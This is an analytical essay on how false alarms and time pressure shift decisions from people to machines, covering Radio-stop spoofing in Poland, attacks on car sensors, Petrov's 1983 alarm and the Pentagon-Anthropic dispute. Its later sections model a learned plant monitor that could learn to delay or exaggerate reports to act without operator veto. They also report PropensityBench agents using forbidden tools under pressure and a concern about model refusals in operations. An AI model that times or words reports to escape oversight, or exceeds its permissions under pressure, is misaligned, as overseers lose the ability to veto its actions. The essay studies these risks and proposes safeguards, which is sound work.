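In August 2023, someone stopped trains across Poland by sending a false alarm over Radio-stop, an old analogue radio system that applies the emergency brakes of every train that receives its alarm signal. Radio-stop uses no learned model and doesn't estimate time to impact. Whoever sends the signal decides that there is an emergency, so the attacker didn't need to forge a position or a speed.

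The first unauthorised signals delayed more than 20 services overnight in the north-west, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). By the end of the weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports. The following Tuesday, they stopped another 25 passenger trains, delaying them by an average of seven minutes. The network operator said in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* that passengers had been in no danger.

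Stopping 25 trains for seven minutes loses about three hours of train time, which is little compared with the harm of a collision that the system can prevent. It was therefore reasonable for the designers to let anyone on the railway stop trains without confirmation from someone else. But they allowed only for mistakes by railway staff and didn't consider that someone might send the signal repeatedly.

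The stops weren't always harmless either. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025), a notice from Poland's internal security agency, describes the arrest of a 57-year-old man in Wrocław in April 2025. He had used Radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on the city's bridges, and the agency said this had risked a major disaster. Whoever sends the signal can choose where the train stops, and passengers can't easily leave a train on a bridge.

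The repair has been slow. In 2024, the operator began replacing 500 old radio sets with ones whose signal is harder to imitate, according to Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure. The operator can switch the analogue system off completely only once digital radio is working. So far it has built digital radio on about 1,600 km of line, less than a tenth of the network.

### Deceived car sensors

Cars are easier to deceive in one respect, because learned models interpret what their cameras record. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that a Tesla could slow down for a flat image of a pedestrian. The rule that slowed the car may have been sound, but the neural network had wrongly classified the image as a person.

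Most false braking probably happens without an attacker. A radar can register strong reflections from a bridge or a metal sign above the road as an object in the car's path. Many early systems therefore ignored stationary objects at higher speeds. This prevented a lot of needless braking, but some cars then failed to brake for a broken-down lorry or a parked fire engine.

An attacker can also hide a real obstacle. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that neural networks overlooked in both camera images and laser-scanner data. When the system misses an obstacle this way, authority never moves to the machine, and a driver who relies on the car gets no warning.

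### Decoys and saturation

An attacker can also shorten the time for each decision with real objects. Suppose two missiles are approaching and an air-defence operator has 60 seconds to identify them both. If the operator divides the time equally, each missile gets 30 seconds, and the operator with a median response time of 10 seconds will be late for 3% of them. Now the attacker adds four decoys that look the same on radar. The missiles are no faster, but each object now gets only 10 seconds, and the operator will be late for half of them.

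The crew then has a strong reason to switch from approving each shot to automatic fire. The decoys can have this effect just by taking up the crew's time, even if they don't deceive the computer. If a friendly aircraft then flies through the same airspace, nobody may be free to notice it.

Decoys can be accidental. In 1991, Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up as they fell, so Patriot's radar tracked several objects instead of one missile, and some interceptors went after debris. Since 2024, Russia has deliberately sent cheap unarmed drones into Ukraine as decoys alongside armed ones. These seem meant mainly to use up interceptors and reveal where the defences are, but they also add to what operators have to deal with.

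A commander can limit automatic fire to objects that no friendly aircraft could resemble, such as a ballistic missile in steep descent, which gives the operator more time to judge the rest. More operators would also help, as would a sensor that can tell decoys from missiles. But the attacker will try to make decoys that trigger automatic fire, so the defenders may still run out of interceptors.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

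On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The system used programmed rules, not a learned model.

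Petrov's job was to tell others whether the warning was real. He could not launch anything himself, but his decision affected how much time pressure they would be under. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had doubted the alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radar hadn't detected anything. He admitted that he had not been sure.

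A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radar could have detected it only in roughly the last 15 minutes. If the warning had been true, Petrov's report could have taken away about half of the leadership's time to decide, take shelter and alert its forces. Millions of people might have died, but an earlier report of the attack would have saved few of those at the targets. Five missiles also couldn't have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the leaders could still have retaliated after waiting.

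The small number of missiles thus made the alarm less credible and less risky to doubt. If the screen had shown a thousand missiles, waiting for radar might have meant losing much of the force on the ground, and an officer with the same doubts would have had a much harder choice.

How close the world came to war is uncertain. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have decided on a nuclear strike based on a single source. If so, others would probably have waited for the radar as well. But in the autumn of 1983 the Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of a surprise attack, and a report that the warning was genuine would have made it harder for them to wait.

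The pause worked because there were minutes to spare and a second kind of sensor that would settle the question. A ship's crew with 14 seconds has neither. The outcome also doesn't show that the officer's judgment was reliable, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night too.

### Checking the signal

#### Independent measurement

The most direct defence is to measure the same thing in another way. Suppose a radar gives a false alarm in one harmless event in 1,000 and a camera in one in 100. If their errors are independent and the machine acts only when both agree, it acts wrongly once in 100,000 harmless events. But if each sensor detects 95% of real dangers, both detect about 90% of them, so the machine misses about twice as many as it would with either sensor alone. That may be acceptable for a missile battery near an airline route, but it may not be for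 emergency braking, where a missed pedestrian is much worse than a needless stop.

For a comparison between sensors to catch errors, the sensors must also fail for different reasons. Neither the camera nor the laser scanner detected the objects that Cao and colleagues designed, so comparing the two would not have helped.

At Washington, the controllers' radar, an independent measurement, showed no aircraft. But pilots must follow the advisory rather than the controller, and letting the tower cancel an advisory would bring back the conflicting instructions that led to the Überlingen collision. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) instead proposes checking the data against other sensors before they reach the collision-avoidance logic. This avoids a dispute between the controller and the cockpit, but every aircraft would need access to the extra measurements.

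#### Plausibility checks

A machine can also check whether a detected object is physically plausible. An airliner can't jump half a mile between two readings, and a real pedestrian has depth. Nassi and colleagues added neural networks that examined an object's depth, lighting and surroundings, and these caught nearly all the false images in their tests.

Researchers disagree about how to handle implausible aircraft data. The survey suggests rejecting tracks that are physically impossible. Smith and colleagues, in their modelling study, would keep unusual data and flag them to the crew, because nobody can be sure that an attacker produced them. This caution is sensible because a real aircraft that is damaged or has a faulty transponder can also produce strange data, and the crew would still need to avoid it. But the crew would have to judge flagged data within the five seconds that TCAS II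 allows them to respond. A careful forger can also keep a false aircraft's data within plausible limits.

The survey also describes monitors that look for a series of false advisories. Longo and colleagues use data that affected aircraft already broadcast to estimate where the false signals come from. In simulations, the median error was 855 metres. In the Washington data, two aircraft were enough to narrow the search to about 4.3 square kilometres within an hour of the first alert. The alerts lasted three hours, so locating the transmitter this way might have ended them much sooner, though not in time to help the first crews. The method assumes a single, stationary transmitter.

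*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to small drones, which broadcast their identity and position by radio. A flight planner that checked for forged positions had fewer near-collisions than one that accepted every message. The planner needs at least four observers to locate a signal's source. With only four, the observers' positions are often unfavourable, so the estimated location can be badly wrong, which makes the drones less safe.

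#### Authenticated signals

With authentication, the sender attaches a cryptographic proof of identity that a forger can't produce. This would stop most forged messages, but Smith and colleagues point out that aviation would have to redesign, standardise and certify the equipment again. Until every aircraft had the new equipment, a receiver that ignored unauthenticated aircraft might fail to warn of a real one, while a receiver that accepted them could be fooled by a forger imitating an old transponder.

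An authenticated message can still be false. An aircraft with a faulty altimeter would send the wrong height with a valid proof of identity. An object that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, either. The Tornado over Kuwait failed to answer because its equipment was broken.

### Limiting the harm from a false signal

No check catches every false signal, so designers also limit what a machine does before the evidence is strong. If a car brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared for half a second and then finds that the obstacle has disappeared, it has lost about 5 km/h. With full braking it would have lost 14 km/h, and the driver behind would have had less time to react. Braking gently first is useful only if the car detects the danger early enough. If it first detects a pedestrian at the last safe moment, it has to brake fully at once. Some actions, such as launching an interceptor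 missile, can't be done gradually.

An attacker can also do serious harm by repeatedly triggering a small action, such as a seven-minute delay every night. Limiting how often the machine may act would stop this, but it would also leave people unprotected if a real emergency followed several false ones. It is usually better to have repeated activations alert someone who can look for the cause.

The remaining defence is a fallback that is safe even if the alarm is false. Standby was a poor fallback for the pilots in the simulator because it removed all warning of real aircraft. Traffic advisories alone were better, because the pilots no longer had to make sudden climbs and descents but still heard about traffic and could ask the controller. But they would have been less protected in a real conflict, as the crew over the Potomac was when it got only a traffic advisory.

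Linking advisories to the autopilot makes the choice of fallback more important, because the aircraft then follows a false advisory without waiting for the pilot to act. According to the survey, false or rapidly changing advisories could make the aircraft unstable and confuse its pilots. If the pilots respond by disconnecting the autopilot, they have to fly by hand in busy airspace while they work out whether the other aircraft exists.

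## Creating urgency to gain autonomy

The false emergencies in the previous section came from broken equipment or outsiders. The people who run a system, or the machine itself, can also shorten the time for a decision, and may gain authority by doing so. *Manufactured urgency* is time pressure that shifts authority and that someone creates, exaggerates or allows to build up. An institution can design or describe a system so that only seconds remain for the decision. An organisation can let time run out by passing on reports late or employing too few people. A machine that controls when it reports a danger can delay the report, withhold part of it or overstate the urgency.

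None of this requires bad faith. Motives are hard to prove, but lost time is easier to measure. If a sensor registers a fault 60 seconds before the last safe moment to act and the operator is told only 10 seconds before it, the operator has lost 50 seconds. If the sensor also first registered the fault at 10 seconds, nobody delayed the warning, although a better sensor might have detected the fault earlier.

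### The 90-second missile

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for military use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

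Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, challenged the limit on autonomous weapons with hypothetical attacks. In the best-known example, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. Accounts differ on how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange and dated it to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, which carries the Washington Post's account, dates the meeting to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. In that account,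 a defence official summarised the answer as an offer to work it out by phone.

Michael gave two versions in March 2026. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had been open to an exception for missile defence but wanted a phone call each time the military needed it. In a podcast that aired the next day, he said Anthropic had granted exceptions for the missile and for a swarm of drones. The podcast remarks quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* do not mention a phone call.

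Anthropic called the claim that officials would have needed its permission "patently false". It told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. AIChief reports that Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, denied in a court declaration that the company had ever sought a role in approving operations. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

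Both sides therefore say that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence in some form, but they disagree about whether it wanted a phone call first.

#### What the scenario supports

If Anthropic did ask for a call, Michael was right to object, because nobody can reach a company, explain the situation and get an answer in 90 seconds while missiles are approaching. But an operator who is already on duty might still be able to approve the interception. Suppose the defenders need 30 of the 90 seconds to track a missile, and the interceptor needs 40 to reach it. The hypothetical operator with a median response time of 10 seconds then has 20 seconds to decide and is late in 12% of cases. If ten missiles arrive at once, the operator has 2 seconds for each and is almost always late. The scenario therefore supports automatic interception of a barrage, provided the machine can identify its targets.

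Michael also said that automatic fire would carry little risk, because the defenders would only be hitting something in space that was coming at them. That claim matters more than the 90 seconds, because the harm a mistake would do sets the minimum evidence needed to fire, however little time there is. Michael is probably right about a warhead on its way down, but a rocket that has just left the ground might be carrying a satellite.

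The 90 seconds also depend on choices the Pentagon has yet to make. A missile fired from China would take roughly half an hour or more to reach the American mainland, so 90 seconds can only be part of its flight. Michael told Pirate Wires that weapons in orbit would have that long to detect the missile, target it and shoot. How much of that time a person gets depends on how the Pentagon designs Golden Dome, including how many sensors and interceptors it buys.

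A shortage of time also doesn't show that a language model should do the work. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can already fire automatically using programmed rules. Michael suggested that AI might tell a warhead from a decoy or choose which weapon to use, but that is a claim about accuracy and needs testing. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on improving their reliability. Having less time doesn't make an unreliable model more reliable, although the model may still be better than no defence at all.

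#### Whether it supports wider permission

Michael wanted permission for all lawful uses, which would also cover autonomous weapons where a person has plenty of time to decide. The missile scenario can't justify that, because it is persuasive only when time is very short and a mistake does little harm.

He also made a better argument, which didn't depend on reaction time. According to SecurityWeek, he said a list of exceptions wouldn't work because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A contract that needed a new exception for every new weapon would be slow to work with, but exceptions can cover whole categories, as the Pentagon's own exemption for local defence against time-critical attacks does. A contract could allow missile defence in the same way without allowing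 everything else. The negotiators also had months to settle this, even if an attack would leave little time to respond.

Anthropic could not have stopped the military from using Claude. The court order describes Anthropic's usage limits as purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

A more serious worry is that Claude itself might refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, a commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's fear that a refusal or a software failure during an operation could put soldiers at risk. An operator who discovers a refusal with 20 seconds left can do very little about it. Testing the model on realistic missions or having a second supplier would reduce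 this risk, and Michael did seek agreements with several companies.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the only real deadline in the dispute. On 24 February 2026, he gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would exclude the company from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A deadline after three months of talks is not unusual, but this one pressed Anthropic to give up its say over the terms. The Pentagon could evidently have waited longer, because when Anthropic refused and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

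### Letting the time run out

An organisation can shorten the time for a decision without changing the machine. Suppose the operator from the earlier examples has 30 seconds to respond to a control-room alarm and is late in 3% of cases. The company then cuts staff, so each alarm waits 15 seconds before anyone is free to look at it. The operator now has 15 seconds and is late in 25% of cases.

The cuts strengthen the case for automation. If a false activation does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the probability of danger needed to justify the machine acting on its own falls from 97% before the cuts to 80% afterwards, even though the sensors are no better and the danger is no greater. The company has saved on wages and can now cite slow operators as a reason to automate.

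The company may not have intended any of this. The single-controller night shifts in Zurich helped leave the crews over Überlingen with less than a minute to resolve the conflict. But the investigators described those shifts as a bad habit, not a plan to give TCAS more authority.

Reports can also arrive late because several harmless delays add up, as with the hospital alarm that took 23 seconds to reach the nurse. A manager who looks only at the last step will see a nurse with too little time, but tracing the delay from the first sensor reading will show that shortening the earlier steps might be cheaper than automating the response.

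### A machine that gains by reporting late

Suppose a learned system monitors a chemical plant and draws up a plan whenever it detects a problem. If it reports the problem early, the operators approve its plan 40% of the time. If it reports so late that nobody can answer in time, it may carry out the plan alone. In training, the system scores 1 if its plan goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting costs it 0.1, because the plant becomes more dangerous in the meantime. The expected scores are

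early report: 0.4

late report: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Reporting late earns 0.5 more. If the designers subtract a penalty *F* for each late report, reporting early pays only if 0.4 is more than 0.9 − *F*, so the penalty must be above 0.5. In general, if the operators approve a share *a* of the plans and waiting costs *w*, the penalty must satisfy

*F* > 1 − *a* − *w*.

If the operators approve 90% of the plans, the system gains nothing by waiting, but if they approve only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 to deter it from waiting. The incentive to report late is therefore strongest when people disagree with the machine most often, which is also when their approval matters most.

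The penalty also has to make up for late reports that nobody notices. If reviewers recognise only one in four late reports, the penalty must exceed 2, which is twice the value of carrying out the plan.

The designers could instead reduce what the system gains by reporting late. Suppose a late report allows it only to slow the plant down, which is worth 0.3 on the same scale. A late report then scores 0.2 and an early one 0.4, so the system does better by reporting early even without a penalty.

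#### Choosing the moment and the wording

A machine that may act unless an operator objects within a time limit can gain authority without reporting late. The same operator, given 20 seconds to object, responds too late in 12% of cases. If being busy raises the operator's median response time from 10 to 20 seconds, half of the objections come too late. A system that learned to ask when the operator is busy would therefore be stopped less often.

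Exaggerating the urgency has the same effect. If the machine reports 10 seconds when 20 remain and closes the veto window early to match, the free operator is also late half the time. Withholding information can work too, because an operator who has to look up a missing pressure reading takes longer to decide.

The scheduling assistants in Electric Elves had an opportunity of this kind, because their five-minute limit often ran out when users were away from their desks. Training did not reward them for making their own decisions, but an assistant rewarded for this would have done best by asking when users were away.

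#### How training could produce the delay

The system can learn to report late without wanting authority or understanding what it is. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes those that score well more likely. Early in training, the timing of the plant system's reports varies slightly by chance; for example, it may sometimes check a sensor twice before reporting. When the second check makes the report late, the plan goes ahead more often and the score is higher, so training makes the second check more common.

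Suppose the system initially reports late in one case in ten, and each round of training raises the odds of a late report by 10%. After 50 rounds, it reports late in 93% of cases. An engineer who reads its code or watches a single incident may see only a system carefully double-checking its sensors.

This can happen only if the system's score depends on whether its own plan goes ahead, and if reporting late lets it act alone during training. If the designers score the system on the condition of the plant, whoever makes the decision, most of the incentive disappears. That score could still favour late reports if operators often rejected good plans, because acting alone would then be better for the plant.

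A system with fixed rules can't learn to delay, but engineers can produce the same result by hand. If they adjust an alarm threshold to maximize successful automatic interventions, they may choose a setting that warns people too late to act, because dangers that operators dealt with early may not appear in the statistics.

### AI agents under pressure

Related experiments have tested whether AI agents break rules when other people put them under pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which covers behaviour such as copying themselves or acquiring resources. It combined each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. All the dangerous tools were simulated.

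In each task, an agent had a safe tool and a harmful one. Its instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained the consequences. The safe tool always returned an error that the agent couldn't fix. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. When the pressure was about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages progressed from automatic notifications to messages from senior executives. A test ended as soon as the agent used the harmful tool.

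On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks before any pressure message and in 46.9% by the end. The second figure is cumulative, so it covers 13 rounds in which the agents could break the rule instead of one. The last column of the table shows the share that would have broken the rule by the end if the chance in every round had been the same as in the first. This calculation is not from the study.

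| Model | Before pressure | By the end | Expected from repetition alone, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

The calculated figures are upper limits, because a model that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again. Only one of the 12 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, exceeded its limit, so repeated chances could in principle explain the whole increase for the other 11. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, since some models made more than 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message. But the size of the effect is much less certain than the two averages suggest, and the repeated errors from the safe tool may also have contributed.

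When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they said no in more than 99% of cases. Giving the tool a harmless name raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warnings stayed the same. Many agents cited the importance of the task to explain their choice, and some explicitly cited the pressure.

This is a problem for any design that lets an agent exceed its normal permissions in an emergency. If the agent itself judges what counts as an emergency, an impatient message from a manager may be enough to make it exceed them. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

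*PropensityBench* tested agents under deadlines that other people set, so it doesn't show whether agents would create urgency to gain authority. None of the accidents described earlier shows a machine doing this either. TCAS II, ETCS and Patriot follow fixed rules and couldn't have learned to do it. For learned systems, the concern is based on the incentive in the plant example.

Developers could test for this behaviour by running an agent through the same incidents twice, once where a late report lets it act alone and once where it doesn't, and comparing when it reports. If it reports later in the first case, training has probably taught it to delay.

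### Remedies and their costs

The party that gains authority when time is short should not also measure the time. If that party is a machine, a separate recorder can log when each sensor first registered a danger. The delay in a late report can then be measured from that reading instead of from the machine's announcement, whose timing the machine controls. If the party is an organisation, a regulator can check how long operators really need and whether enough of them are on duty.

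A separate recorder costs money and can be wrong. It may also disagree with the machine's own clock during an emergency, so the designers have to decide in advance which one takes precedence. Otherwise an operator may face a contradiction like the one the Tupolev's crew faced over Überlingen. The recorder also can't rely on the machine's learned model to decide what counts as a danger, since it would then miss whatever the model missed or ignored.

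#### Counting late handovers as failures

A late handover should count as a failure even if the machine's action turned out well. Without this rule, a good outcome hides that nobody had a chance to decide. For a learned system, the rule becomes the penalty *F* in its training. An organisation applies it by recording an automatic shutdown after a late report as a fault, rather than as proof that the automation works.

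The penalty encourages the machine to report too much. Suppose the plant system sees a sign that leads to a real emergency with probability *q*, and a false report costs it *k*. With the numbers used above, reporting early pays if

*q*(*F* − 0.5) > (1 − *q*)*k*.

If *k* is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.6, the system reports any danger with a probability above about 9%. If the penalty is 1.5, it reports anything above 1%, and operators may face 99 false reports for each real emergency. They will then respond more slowly and lose some of the time the early reports were meant to give them. Raising *k*, the deduction for a false report, to 0.1 brings the threshold back to 9%. The designers therefore have to set the penalty and *k* together, and will need data on how often each kind of sign leads to an emergency.

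The rule can also be unfair, because some dangers appear without warning and a machine can be penalized even if it reports them at once. The penalty should apply only if the recorder shows that the machine had evidence it could have reported earlier.

#### Buying time first

The designers can also require the machine to try an action that gives people more time before it carries out its own plan. For example, a plant can reduce its output and a car can slow down. A late report is then less useful for gaining authority, because the operators still get a chance to answer. The drawback is lost production or a slower journey, often for a danger that wasn't real.

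#### Narrow authority that expires

Limiting what the machine may do in an emergency is the most dependable remedy, because it works even if nobody notices the delay. In the plant example, a system that could only slow the plant down had no reason to wait. But a narrow permission may not fit an emergency that nobody foresaw, which was essentially Michael's objection to a list of exceptions. Designers can partly answer that objection by basing the permission on what the action can harm instead of on a list of scenarios. For example, a rule that lets the machine intercept any uncrewed object on course for a base covers weapons that don't exist yet.

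The machine's authority should also expire, so that it doesn't outlast the threat, as it can when a Patriot battery stays in automatic mode. Who may renew it matters as much as how long it lasts. If the commander who benefits from automatic fire can renew it by pressing a button, renewal will soon become routine. If a higher headquarters has to agree, a broken radio link could leave the battery without automatic mode when it's needed. One compromise is to let the commander renew it once and require outside approval after that.

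#### Reviewing every activation

A reviewer should establish when the first sign of danger appeared, when a person heard about it, and whether a less drastic action would have been enough. The reviewer also needs the cases in which people decided in time, or automatic action will seem to be the only thing that prevents accidents.

The amount of review work depends on how often the machine acts. Investigators can examine each of the roughly 15 manoeuvre advisories a month near Reagan National Airport, but nobody could examine every case of a car braking by itself. If reviewers examine only a random 5% of cases, a penalty that would have to exceed 0.5 under full review must exceed 10 instead. It would be better for software to calculate the lost time in every case and for reviewers to examine the worst ones, provided the times come from the separate recorder.

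### Who declares the emergency

The same problem arises in constitutions, because a government that can declare an emergency may gain power by doing so. Khakee notes in *Securing Democracy?* that political leaders can have a strong reflex to use emergency powers when they face sudden and unfamiliar threats.

A traditional safeguard is that whoever declares the emergency should not receive the power. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) sets out a typology of emergency powers, with the dictatorship of the Roman republic as the classic model. The Senate called for a dictator, and a consul appointed one, normally somebody else, for at most six months. The dictator had great power but had not declared the emergency. The consul lost authority by appointing him, so had little reason to exaggerate the danger. The safeguard failed when Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for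 life.

Modern constitutions divide these roles in different ways. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* measures emergency powers with an index of six elements and sorts constitutions into six groups. The US president can both declare a national emergency and use the powers that come with it. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress generally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end it against the president's will. Presidents have kept the emergency declared during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis in force for more than 45 years. An expiry date is a weak limit if the holder of the power can extend it.

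The comparison has limits, because no legislature can meet in the 90 seconds before a missile arrives. For a machine, people have to separate the roles beforehand. One group can define what counts as an emergency, an independent sensor can check whether those conditions are met, and the machine that acts can be kept from influencing either.

In many accepted systems, the same machine declares the emergency and takes control. Auto GCAS determines by itself that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then takes over the controls. Pilots can accept this because the system has control for only a few seconds and can only roll level and pull up. The case for having someone else declare the emergency gets stronger as the system's authority becomes broader and lasts longer.

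#### Urgency in the Anthropic case

The dispute over Claude also led to a legal argument about urgency. After Anthropic refused his terms, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. One lets the government shorten the usual procedure if national security urgently requires it. An official who finds that a case is urgent gains the power to act before the company can respond.

In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the question of what counts as urgent enough for this one of several "novel and difficult questions". But it left the designation in force while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

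In September, the court upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. A month earlier, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had struck down the designation under the other law. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had shown no urgency to justify acting before Anthropic could respond. She also pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company immediately after calling it a risk.

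The courts provided the separate review that a declaration of urgency needs, but the appeals court took more than six months to decide. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely. The case was still open in November.
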